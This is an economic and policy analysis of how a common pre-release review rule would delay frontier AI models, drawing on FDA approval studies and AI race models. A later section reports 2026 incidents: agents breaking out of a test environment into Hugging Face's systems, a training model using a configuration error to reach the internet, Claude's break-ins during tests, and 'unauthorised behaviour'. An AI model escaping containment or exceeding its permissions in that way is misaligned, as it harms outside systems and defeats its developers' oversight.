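A review can also take longer because no similar product has been through it before. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, used three decades of FDA approvals for high-risk medical devices to compare the first device in each new product category with those that followed. Approval took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer for the first device, which implies about 28 months compared with 21. She estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

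Stern found that technological novelty had little to do with why the first device of its kind took longer to approve. In a 2014 version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, she estimated that later applicants' approval times fell by about 40% once the FDA had published objective guidelines on what an application should contain and how the agency would judge it.

Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, are a good example. The FDA first approved one in 1983. From 1998 it put some modified versions in a new category, and these took longer to approve even though the agency had years of experience with the technology, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. After the FDA published guidance for four other types of device, approval times fell:

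- by 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents
- by 5.5 months for other stents used in blood vessels
- by 4.9 months for catheter ablation devices
- by 2.8 months for heart valves

Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, since reviewers learn from each application and the FDA chooses which devices to write guidance for. But the defibrillator example suggests that experience alone is not always enough.

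Drugs show the opposite pattern. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000 and found that the FDA approved early treatments for a disease faster than later ones. It was also quicker with large companies, mainly because it knew them from previous applications. Stern attributes the contrast between drugs and devices to two factors: drugs resemble each other more than devices do, and the FDA has regulated them for longer. A company with a new drug knows what kind of trial to run, even if nobody has treated that disease before.

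Frontier models currently look more like medical devices than medicines. When OpenAI submitted GPT-5.6, it had no published test to prepare for. If a routine AI review took 30 days and the first model with a new capability took 34% longer, that model would wait about 10 more days. The median lead on Epoch's index is about seven weeks, so the extra wait would take away about a fifth of that lead. The next lab would benefit from whatever the reviewers had learned.

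Small companies have more trouble with unclear rules. In Stern's 2014 version, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among first entrants to a device market than among followers. According to *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software*, a lack of knowledge can keep medical software companies in Europe, especially start-ups, out of the market. Few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, so these problems matter less for a rule that covers only the largest developers.

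### How well the evidence applies to AI

Medical reviews are far too slow for AI. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* examined 27 devices that the FDA chose for priority review between 2006 and 2013. The median review still took 15 months, and the median main clinical trial before it took three years.

Comparing delays as a share of a product's life makes more sense. In her 2014 version, Stern estimated that a 7.2-month delay could cost a device about 8% of its lifetime revenue. If a model is profitable for 120 days, as in the earlier example, it might lose the same share from a delay of about 10 days, provided its rivals launch on schedule.

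A common rule would delay those rivals too, so a lab's lead would not necessarily shrink. Some patented products are worse off because a delay uses up part of their patent term. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that in the EU, a medical device's patent expires on the same date however long the assessment takes, whereas a medicine can get extra protection to make up for the lost time. The article cites an economic model in which companies would put about 13% more effort into developing the highest-risk devices for Europe if those devices got three extra years of protection.

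There is also no good reason to expect a 61% fall in the number of models. The 1962 law made companies run expensive trials for every drug, while a review costing a few million dollars would add little to the cost of training a frontier model. Labs might still respond as the drug companies did and concentrate on their most valuable products. If every release needs a review, a lab has a reason to combine three small updates into one large one. Releases would then be further apart, even if the lab's research continued at the same speed.

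An approved drug keeps the same formula for years, but a lab can change a model in an afternoon if it runs the model on its own servers. Anthropic built new guardrails for Fable within 19 days. Developers can therefore fix some problems after launch, which weakens the case for a long review beforehand. Review also becomes more burdensome if every fix needs a new approval. Medical software has the same problem, and since 2022 US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the company doesn't have to apply again for each one. An AI rule could similarly allow advance approval of plans for new safeguards and minor updates.

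A long review is easier to justify for models with published weights, which the developer can't fix or recall once people have downloaded them.

In a typical drug trial, some patients take the drug and others don't, and researchers compare the results. Researchers have no equally well-established way to test whether an AI agent is safe. Stern's findings suggest that publishing the criteria would save time. But device guidance can serve applicants for years, while each version of an AI standard might help only a few models if Ball is right that it could be out of date in three months. A regulator could perhaps publish the procedure and the required evidence, which should last longer, and update the test questions separately.

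It would also be hard to tell whether an AI reviewer was doing a good job. Carpenter could check the FDA's decisions because the agency keeps public records of warnings and withdrawals. No comparable record exists for AI models, and CAISI has stopped publishing its safety reports. If a deadline led to careless reviews, outside researchers might have no way of finding out.

**Harm to other people.** Peltzman judged the value of drugs by what people bought after they had some experience with them. This is reasonable when the person who buys a useless pill is the one who loses money. It doesn't work for a model that helps a criminal attack a hospital, because the criminal's willingness to pay doesn't measure the harm to patients. A calculation based on sales would overstate the cost of blocking such a model.

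The estimate by Philipson and colleagues has a similar limit. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, so withdrawing it prevents most further damage. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could hurt millions of people who never used the model, and withdrawing the model would not undo that harm. So even though faster drug reviews did more good than harm, faster AI reviews might not. But slow reviews can also harm people who never use the model. If a hospital's security team has to wait two months for a model that finds software flaws, its patients are exposed to those flaws for two more months.

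## How competition changes when the same rule binds every lab

A lab that holds a model back for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival. This is one reason companies may do too little to reduce risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A common standard removes that worry, because the rival has to wait as well. Whether it also slows releases across the field depends on what the labs would have done without it.

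### Two labs and one market

Suppose two labs are about to release similar models into a market worth 10 in revenue. If they release together, each gets 5. If one releases first, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. Each lab can run the full safety tests, or skip some and release sooner. Skipping tests costs a lab 1 on average, through accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. The table gives lab A's earnings first and lab B's second.

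| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| **A rushes** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If lab B tests, lab A earns 6 by rushing and 5 by testing. If B rushes, A earns 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. Rushing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both rush and earn 4, although each would earn 5 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs would therefore vote for a rule that makes them both test, even though neither would test alone.

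Such a rule needs a large penalty. A lab that breaks it while its rival complies gains 1 on top of the 5 it would earn by complying, so the expected fine has to be more than a fifth of a compliant lab's earnings. New York's maximum fines would be far too small.

Now suppose that the delay from full testing also reduces each lab's earnings by 2. If both labs test, they earn 3 each, less than the 4 each they earn when both rush, so they would oppose the rule. Because the rule lowers their combined earnings from 8 to 6, it is worthwhile only if the two rushed releases would do more than 2 in damage to other people. The damage would have to be greater still if customers also lose something by waiting.

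The two versions fit one pattern. Call the cost of rushing r and the cost of testing t. The labs want the rule if r is greater than t. A lab gains by rushing if r is less than t + 2, where 2 is the advantage of being first instead of level. So there are three possibilities:

- If r is below t, the labs would rather all rush, and a rule slows them against their wishes.
- If r is between t and t + 2, they want a rule because they can't hold back on their own.
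- If r is above t + 2, they test anyway and a rule delays nothing.

Liability law could change which case applies to the labs. If t is 2, they would support the rule if courts made rushing cost them 3 instead of 1, and they would test even without a rule if rushing cost them more than 4.

The result also depends on the 7–3 split. In the first version, if the first lab took only 5.5, a lab that rushed against a careful rival would earn 4.5 instead of 5. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield acknowledge in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that being second often has its own advantages, such as learning from the leader's research, so their analysis applies only to markets where being first is worth at least a moderate amount.

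### When labs can hold back without a rule

Askell and her co-authors, who were all at OpenAI, asked what would help companies cooperate on safety. A company is more likely to be careful if it trusts its rivals to be careful, everyone gains a lot from shared caution, it loses little when a rival cheats, it gains little by cheating itself, and everyone's cheating would lead to large losses.

In the two-lab example, trusting B isn't enough to make A test. If A thinks B will test with probability p, A expects 3 + 2p from testing and 4 + 2p from rushing, so rushing is better by 1 however much A trusts B. For A to prefer testing, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for rushing or customers who pay more for a safer model.

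But Askell and colleagues point out that looking at a single round makes the problem seem harder than it is, because real companies meet again. If A rushes today, B can rush at every later release. A gains 1 now and loses 1 each time after that, so A does better by holding back as long as it values its next release at least half as much as this one. Labs that release a model every two or three months should easily meet that condition. This reasoning fails if one release could settle the contest for good, or if B can't tell whether A ran the tests. The labs might also run into competition law if they made the agreement themselves.

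*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and when the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If that risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, and at high levels racing is no longer stable. A common speed limit would therefore make the most difference at low risk, where it would slow firms that want to race, and at intermediate risk, where it could give them the outcome they both prefer.

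Restraint is harder in this model if a firm can hide a new system until release. The longer a cheating firm can hide the system, the bigger the lead it can gain before its rival responds. This is a reason for a common standard to cover internal deployment, even if its main purpose is to govern releases.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and examine what happens when stopping is permanent. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If each sees the other's decision immediately, both stop by a definite point. If they learn of it too slowly, they can keep racing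 until a disaster happens. Learning faster doesn't always help, because a firm then also loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. A regulator that inspects both firms avoids this problem, since neither has to rely on watching the other.

### Close rivals and low safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a race in which the team with the highest score wins, and a team can raise its score by cutting safety. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

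The size of the leader's advantage determines how much safety it can afford. Suppose teams know each other's capabilities and each unit of safety costs one unit of score. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures how much it minds losing. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up could just overtake it by choosing safety of s − Δ, which is also what it would earn on average. If it lets the leader win, it earns (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore hold off the challenge only if its safety is no higher than:

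**s = Δ/e**

Safety can't exceed 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%. Leads are usually smaller when there are more teams. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With e at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

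A common minimum safety level can raise safety above the minimum itself. If no team may go below 0.5, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 can choose a safety level of 0.7 and still win, because the runner-up can't cut safety far enough to overtake it. This lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 30%. The model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to estimate how many weeks the extra safety would take.

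*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people behave this way. A player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour appeared to affect how safely the player acted, though these patterns came from exploratory analysis, not planned tests. The race was also short, and unsafe choices put only the player's own payoff at risk.

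Competition can also increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several rivals that build products on it. Competition generally led the product companies to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit. The supplier, whose position is like a frontier lab's, could still invest too little because other companies received part of the benefit. Market pressure may therefore be a poor substitute for a common standard at the labs, even where it works well for the businesses that use their models.

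### When a rule would help and when it would only delay

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked in *To regulate or not* how dangerous an AI race has to be before regulation helps. Developers in their model complete a fixed number of steps to win a large prize. Those who skip safety work move s times as fast but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The probability of a setback is p for developers who always skip safety work. Developers copy strategies that seem to earn more.

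In a short race for a very large prize, two thresholds matter. If everyone skips safety work, they finish s times as fast and keep their gains with probability 1 − p. The group does better by being careful when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or:

**p > 1 − 1/s**

But a careless developer who competes with a careful one arrives first and takes the whole prize. Because of this extra reward, careful behaviour spreads by itself only at a higher level of risk:

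**p > 1 − 1/(3s)**

If skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, developers skip safety work even though they would do better as a group by being careful, so a rule helps. Above 0.78, they are careful without a rule. Below 0.33, a rule makes them worse off because the gain from speed outweighs the risk it removes. A race of 100 steps takes careful developers 100 rounds and careless ones about 67, so an effective rule would make the race 50% longer. Between the two thresholds, the reduction in risk justifies that delay.

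These thresholds shouldn't be used to set policy for real models. Han and colleagues measured welfare by the developers' average payoff, so if a setback also hurts the public, regulation becomes worthwhile at a risk below 0.33. Their results also change with the length of the race. When the big prize is far away, careful developers often do well without a rule, and under some conditions encouraging more risk even raises welfare in the model.

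*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a competitor's interest at all, arguing that it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) In the two-lab example, this is like arguing that rushing lowers a lab's payoff by 3 instead of 1. A lab would then get 4 by rushing against a careful rival, less than the 5 from testing, so both labs would test even without a rule. Much of the disagreement about whether labs are trapped in a race is about how much of the harm from an accident would fall on them.

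*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines release timing when two firms can each release a product immediately or spend a period testing it first. An early release shows the market whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Competition can lead firms to release earlier or later than would maximize their combined profits. If being first is valuable, both may release too early. But if private tests are not very informative and the two products share the same risks, each firm may wait to learn from the other's release.

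A mandatory delay would have a large effect on firms that were about to rush and little or no effect on firms that were already waiting. Some firms rush only because they expect a rival to rush. A rule that each firm trusted to bind the other could prevent this, and both might welcome it. Choi and his co-authors think direct rules based on risk assessment, such as the EU AI Act, may be justified when policymakers can do little to reduce the advantage of being first. Their assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product fits a chatbot much better than published model weights.

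### Limits on research and requirements for safety

Most of these models give no figure in months. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how long labs would take to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for developing more capable AI. Moving faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of every lab.

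A competing lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total danger by at least:

**Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

N is the number of labs. The monthly discount rate, r, is 0.25%. The strength of the link between a head start and the odds of winning, κ, is 0.075, and the prize's share of the industry's value, π, is one half. With three labs, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so the threshold is about 8.3%. When one rule sets the same pace for everyone, no lab gains or loses a head start, and the labs as a group count all of the danger. The threshold then falls to r, or 0.25%, so together they would accept many delays that none of them would accept alone.

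| Case | Time to the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| One lab of three slows down alone | About 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| A common limit on research binds all three | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |

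The 20-month figure comes from entering the rivals' research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates. When only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The first arrival then comes about two months later than in a full race, compared with 51 months later when the rule binds all three labs.

These numbers are illustrations. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. A racing lab's threshold falls from 8.3% to 1.7% if the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the race. In the fastest case, labs put 95% of their computing power into research and 5% into safety, leaving none for customers, which no real company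 could keep up for long.

Unlike the limit on research in Gan's model, a common requirement to do more safety work could make AI development both safer and faster. If all three labs must use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Because speed is then less dangerous, the labs raise research from 50% to 75%. By the same formula, they finish in about 16 months instead of 18.

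The model has no stage for pre-release review, so it can't show how long a review would delay a launch. Still, a review that leaves labs free to choose their research pace is more like the safety requirement than the limit on research. Gan similarly concludes that the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 would not slow the race in the model, because it calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

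### One cautious lab compared with a rule for all

A delay shared by every lab affects the public more than a delay by one lab, because leads are so short that rivals would soon make up for a brief delay by one lab. For example, labs A, B and C might plan to release record-setting models on 1 June, 1 July and 1 August. If only A waits 30 days, the public gets A's improvement a month late, but B's model arrives on time and the field is back on schedule. If all three wait 30 days, every new record is a month late.

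Rivals might also react to the cautious lab. In Gan's model, when one of N equally fast labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps without winning. That threshold is 3 times with three labs and 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. A single lab's restraint is therefore more likely to make its rivals speed up when there are more labs.

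However, companies that agree not to compete on safety can still compete on research, as Askell and her co-authors note. In the two-lab example, the first lab to release still takes 7 of the 10. A common rule stops a lab from releasing first by skipping tests, so it may buy more chips or hire more engineers instead. If training then finishes sooner, that offsets part of the delay from testing.

Labs may also race to submit their models for review. If the reviewer can handle only one model at a time, the first lab to submit is the first to release, and it earns 7 instead of the 5 it would earn in a tie. This gives labs a good reason to submit unfinished models. More models then fail and need a second review, which lengthens the queue for everyone. The reviewer could discourage this by letting labs book slots in advance or by charging for failed submissions. It could also clear both models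 on the same day, but then the lab that was ready first would have to wait for the other.

A common minimum can lead labs that test for longer to cut back to it. Suppose one lab tests its models for 45 days and another for 10, and a new rule requires 30. The second lab has to add 20 days, but the first may cut 15 because it no longer has to show that it is better than a rival everyone distrusts. If it does, its models come out about two weeks earlier, and average testing time rises only from 27.5 days to 30, so the field hardly slows down. The worst releases are still safer, which may matter most. The first lab has a reason to keep testing for 45 days if customers can see that it does more and will pay for it.

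### Why an equal rule is an unequal burden

Some compliance costs are about the same for every company. For a lab that submits one model a year, the $3.4 million review fee estimated earlier is 0.7% of $500 million in annual revenue but less than 0.02% of $20 billion. Lawyers, safety staff and paperwork also take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. The wait for approval also hurts a small company more, because a developer with only one product may have nothing else to sell until the reviewer clears it.

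Other burdens fall mainly on the leader. The first model with a new capability may be delayed while the reviewer works out how to test it, as often happens with the first medical device of its kind. If the delay in the two-lab example lasts until the second lab has a similar model ready, the labs split the market equally and the leader earns nothing extra for doing the harder work. The leader then has less reason to rush, but also less reason to be first at all. If both labs would rather be second, the best available capability will rise more slowly than the length of the review alone would suggest.

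Large companies can profit from an expensive rule if it drives out smaller competitors, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. In the version of the example where testing costs 2, the rule cuts each lab's profit from 4 to 3 if both stay in the market. But if the smaller lab can't afford the tests and leaves, the larger one earns all 10 and pays 2 for testing, so its profit doubles from 4 to 8. A big lab's support for strict rules is therefore weak evidence that the rules are good for safety. It isn't evidence that they are bad for safety either, since a lab facing the original prisoner's dilemma would support the same rule without wanting to drive out rivals.

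The rule would still be necessary if the smaller lab were driven out. Without the rule, the remaining lab would earn 9 if it skipped the tests and 8 if it ran them. It would skip them because most of the damage from an accident would fall on other people.

### Regulatory capture and the number of competitors

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warned in 2026 that government action on AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The Civitas Institute argues that a barrier around the leading companies reduces competition and innovation, whether mergers or regulators create it.

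Race models also suggest that fewer competitors would mean slower progress, though modelers often see this as an advantage. In Gan's model, two labs take 27.7 months to make the progress that five make in 14.6. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when more firms share the same total, the industry devotes a larger share to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a certain number of firms, each one races even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. They conclude that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare.

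If a common standard drove some labs out, it would probably delay progress by more than the time its reviews take. Critics of regulatory capture could count the extra delay as a further harm, though people who want slower development could see it as a further benefit. The delay would be smaller if the remaining labs took over their rivals' chips and investors, because in the same model firms with more resources always reach the goal sooner. Having fewer labs would also mean higher prices and less choice for customers, effects that these models mostly don't include.

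Review fees would probably not drive out many frontier labs, since a $3.4 million fee is at most about 3% of the cost of building the most advanced systems. Long or unpredictable delays would hurt a lab with little cash more than the fees would. Access to officials could also matter more than fees. Large companies reportedly saw the confidential review framework, while most open-source developers did not.

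The usual reply to the charge of regulatory capture is to exempt small companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers as companies rather than regulating particular models. For example, the rules could cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year or plans to this year. By their count, only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. A high threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance, makes the rules less likely to concentrate the market and lets a small regulator focus on the companies that matter most.

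They also think spending is a better measure than the computing power used to train a model. OpenAI's o1-mini was better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models, but its training almost certainly used too little computing power to reach the common threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to create artificial training data. Two states could decide differently, so the same model could be subject to the law in one and exempt in the other. A company could also design its models to stay just below the threshold. A billion dollars of spending is harder to hide, and the list of companies that spend that much changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

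Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products change quickly and whose internal failures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Medicines change slowly, so they are better suited to being regulated one at a time. Regulating the company would also cover dangers that have little to do with any single model, such as the theft of a lab's research secrets or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the rules should require. If the rules were mainly company audits, they would delay few launches. But the threshold that determines which companies are covered could also be used to decide which ones must submit every model for review.

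A size threshold for mandatory reviews can bring back the original problem. Suppose the law makes lab A run the full tests but exempts lab B because it spends less. B can rush and earn 6 while A earns 3, just as if A had been cautious on its own. This does little harm if B's models are too weak to attract A's customers. But if B is close behind, A will lose business to a less careful rival, and A's delay will do much less to slow the field. The threshold therefore has to cover every lab that could realistically be first and exempt the rest.

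A threshold can also affect how companies grow. A developer that spends $950 million a year might forgo spending another $100 million to stay below the threshold and avoid new obligations. That would slow its own models and leave the leaders with one fewer serious rival. The obligations could instead increase gradually with spending, so that no small increase triggers them all at once. But a fast-growing lab would then spend longer under weaker rules, while it may be taking the most risks to catch up.

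## Delays the labs chose for themselves

In 2026 no American rule required every lab to wait before training or releasing a model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each chose to delay some of their work. These delays are the best evidence of what labs do without a common standard, and therefore of how much delay a standard would add.

Many of these delays affected pretraining, which is the first and largest round of training, or reinforcement learning, in which the model then practises tasks and gets a reward for good results.

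| What the lab held back | Length | Reason or trigger | Rivals' releases meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | xAI's Grok 4.6 at about the same time (12 August) |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same | The same |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Claude's break-ins during tests | The same |
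| Meta: release of a Muse model | Unclear, disclosed by mid-September | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | An agent reached the internet during training | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September); preview of Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when reported on 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour | Gemini 4 Argon preview; Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) |
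| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Open-ended, disclosed on 30 November | Filters against misuse not good enough | Pause still recent in December |
| Anthropic: full internal use of one frontier model | Unclear, disclosed on 30 November | More testing and monitoring needed | Unclear |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Higher safety standard; no incident | Delay still running in December |

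Anthropic described its paused training environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Meta entry comes from ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg cited that delay while implying the industry did not need a general slowdown. The dates for Grok, Opus and Gemini come from reports by 9to5Mac, Reuters and 9to5Google.

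### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later let individual jobs resume after checking them. It also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it hardened its systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the changes to the attack and to early signs that Astra might be exceptionally capable at hacking.

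OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development too. A model would reach the Critical level for hacking if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt development until it has "specified" suitable safeguards. A group of OpenAI's leaders advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

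On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It slowed development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but it did not stop all work on the model. Since OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, it is debatable whether its framework required a full halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and declared the safeguards sufficient. The rollout began two days later.

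The process took 27 days from the first warning to the rollout. That is close to the 30 days that the June executive order allows the government, but here the company set the requirements and judged whether it had met them. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, but does not say how many days the release was delayed. Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, which is about the company's usual interval between releases, though it might have come out sooner without the extra work.

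The paused training is more likely to affect later models. The largest run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August, was for future versions of Astra, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security imposed significant costs and delays on frontier research. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

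OpenAI also now monitors its models' activity much more closely, and staff are expected to stop a suspicious job if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs, so with a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could do about 17% less of that work. Unlike a two-week pause, this permanent increase could lengthen every interval between releases unless the company buys more chips.

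OpenAI's September pause followed another escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

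During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents look for ways out of the research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some link to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company fixed the flaws and now trains its most capable models without internet access.

The two pauses stopped at least some of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning for about 25 of the 72 days between 21 July, when it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, and 1 October. That is a substantial interruption for a company that releases a new model about every two months. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart. In October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.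 OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished or nearly finished model. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the company said it had to balance the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October. Of OpenAI's delays in 2026, this one most clearly affected general availability, and the company did not say how long it would last.

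### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in an essay. News reports disagree about what the company delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a public release. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, says Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January.

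The essay's wording supports the Associated Press's account. Amodei applied the six weeks to pretraining and separately described two other delays, which Johnson appears to have merged with the pretraining delay. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models, and this pushed back some launches. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Neither delay has a stated length. Fable 5.2 went on general sale on 9 November, so the release pause either began after that date or applies only to more advanced models.

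According to Scripps News, Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. The wait doesn't have to delay public release, since customers could have the model while the company's own researchers wait. It could still slow the next model, because AI now does much of the research.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" in which leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. He said the US lead over the main Chinese developers is rarely more than six to twelve months, and six weeks would be 12% to 23% of a lead that long. Release data broadly support him. The median lead on Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could use up most of a typical lead. At its recent trend, the index rises about 1.6 points in six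 weeks.

The delay may lose Anthropic more progress than those averages suggest, because of the company's pace. The evaluator METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, losing six weeks of work in late 2026 means losing about as much progress as Anthropic made in twelve weeks in late 2025.

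Starting pretraining six weeks late may not delay the model's launch by six weeks. The company can use the chips for other research in the meantime. If it also builds some safeguards earlier than it otherwise would, it may need less time for them before launch. The delay could also grow, because Amodei said he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These changes suggest that the company was doing more than waiting. The staff moves may also slow its other projects, because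 many of the first people to move came from the teams that train and run models.

All of this is Anthropic's own account, published 11 days after its initial public offering, the largest on record. A reputation for safety has commercial value, so a company behind schedule for technical reasons would have an incentive to call the delay a safety measure. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did this. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, so investors evidently did not punish the company, although other news can also move a share price.

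### Competitor clauses

A safety framework can include a competitor clause, which lets a lab relax its own requirements because of what rivals do. OpenAI added one in April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk". If another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

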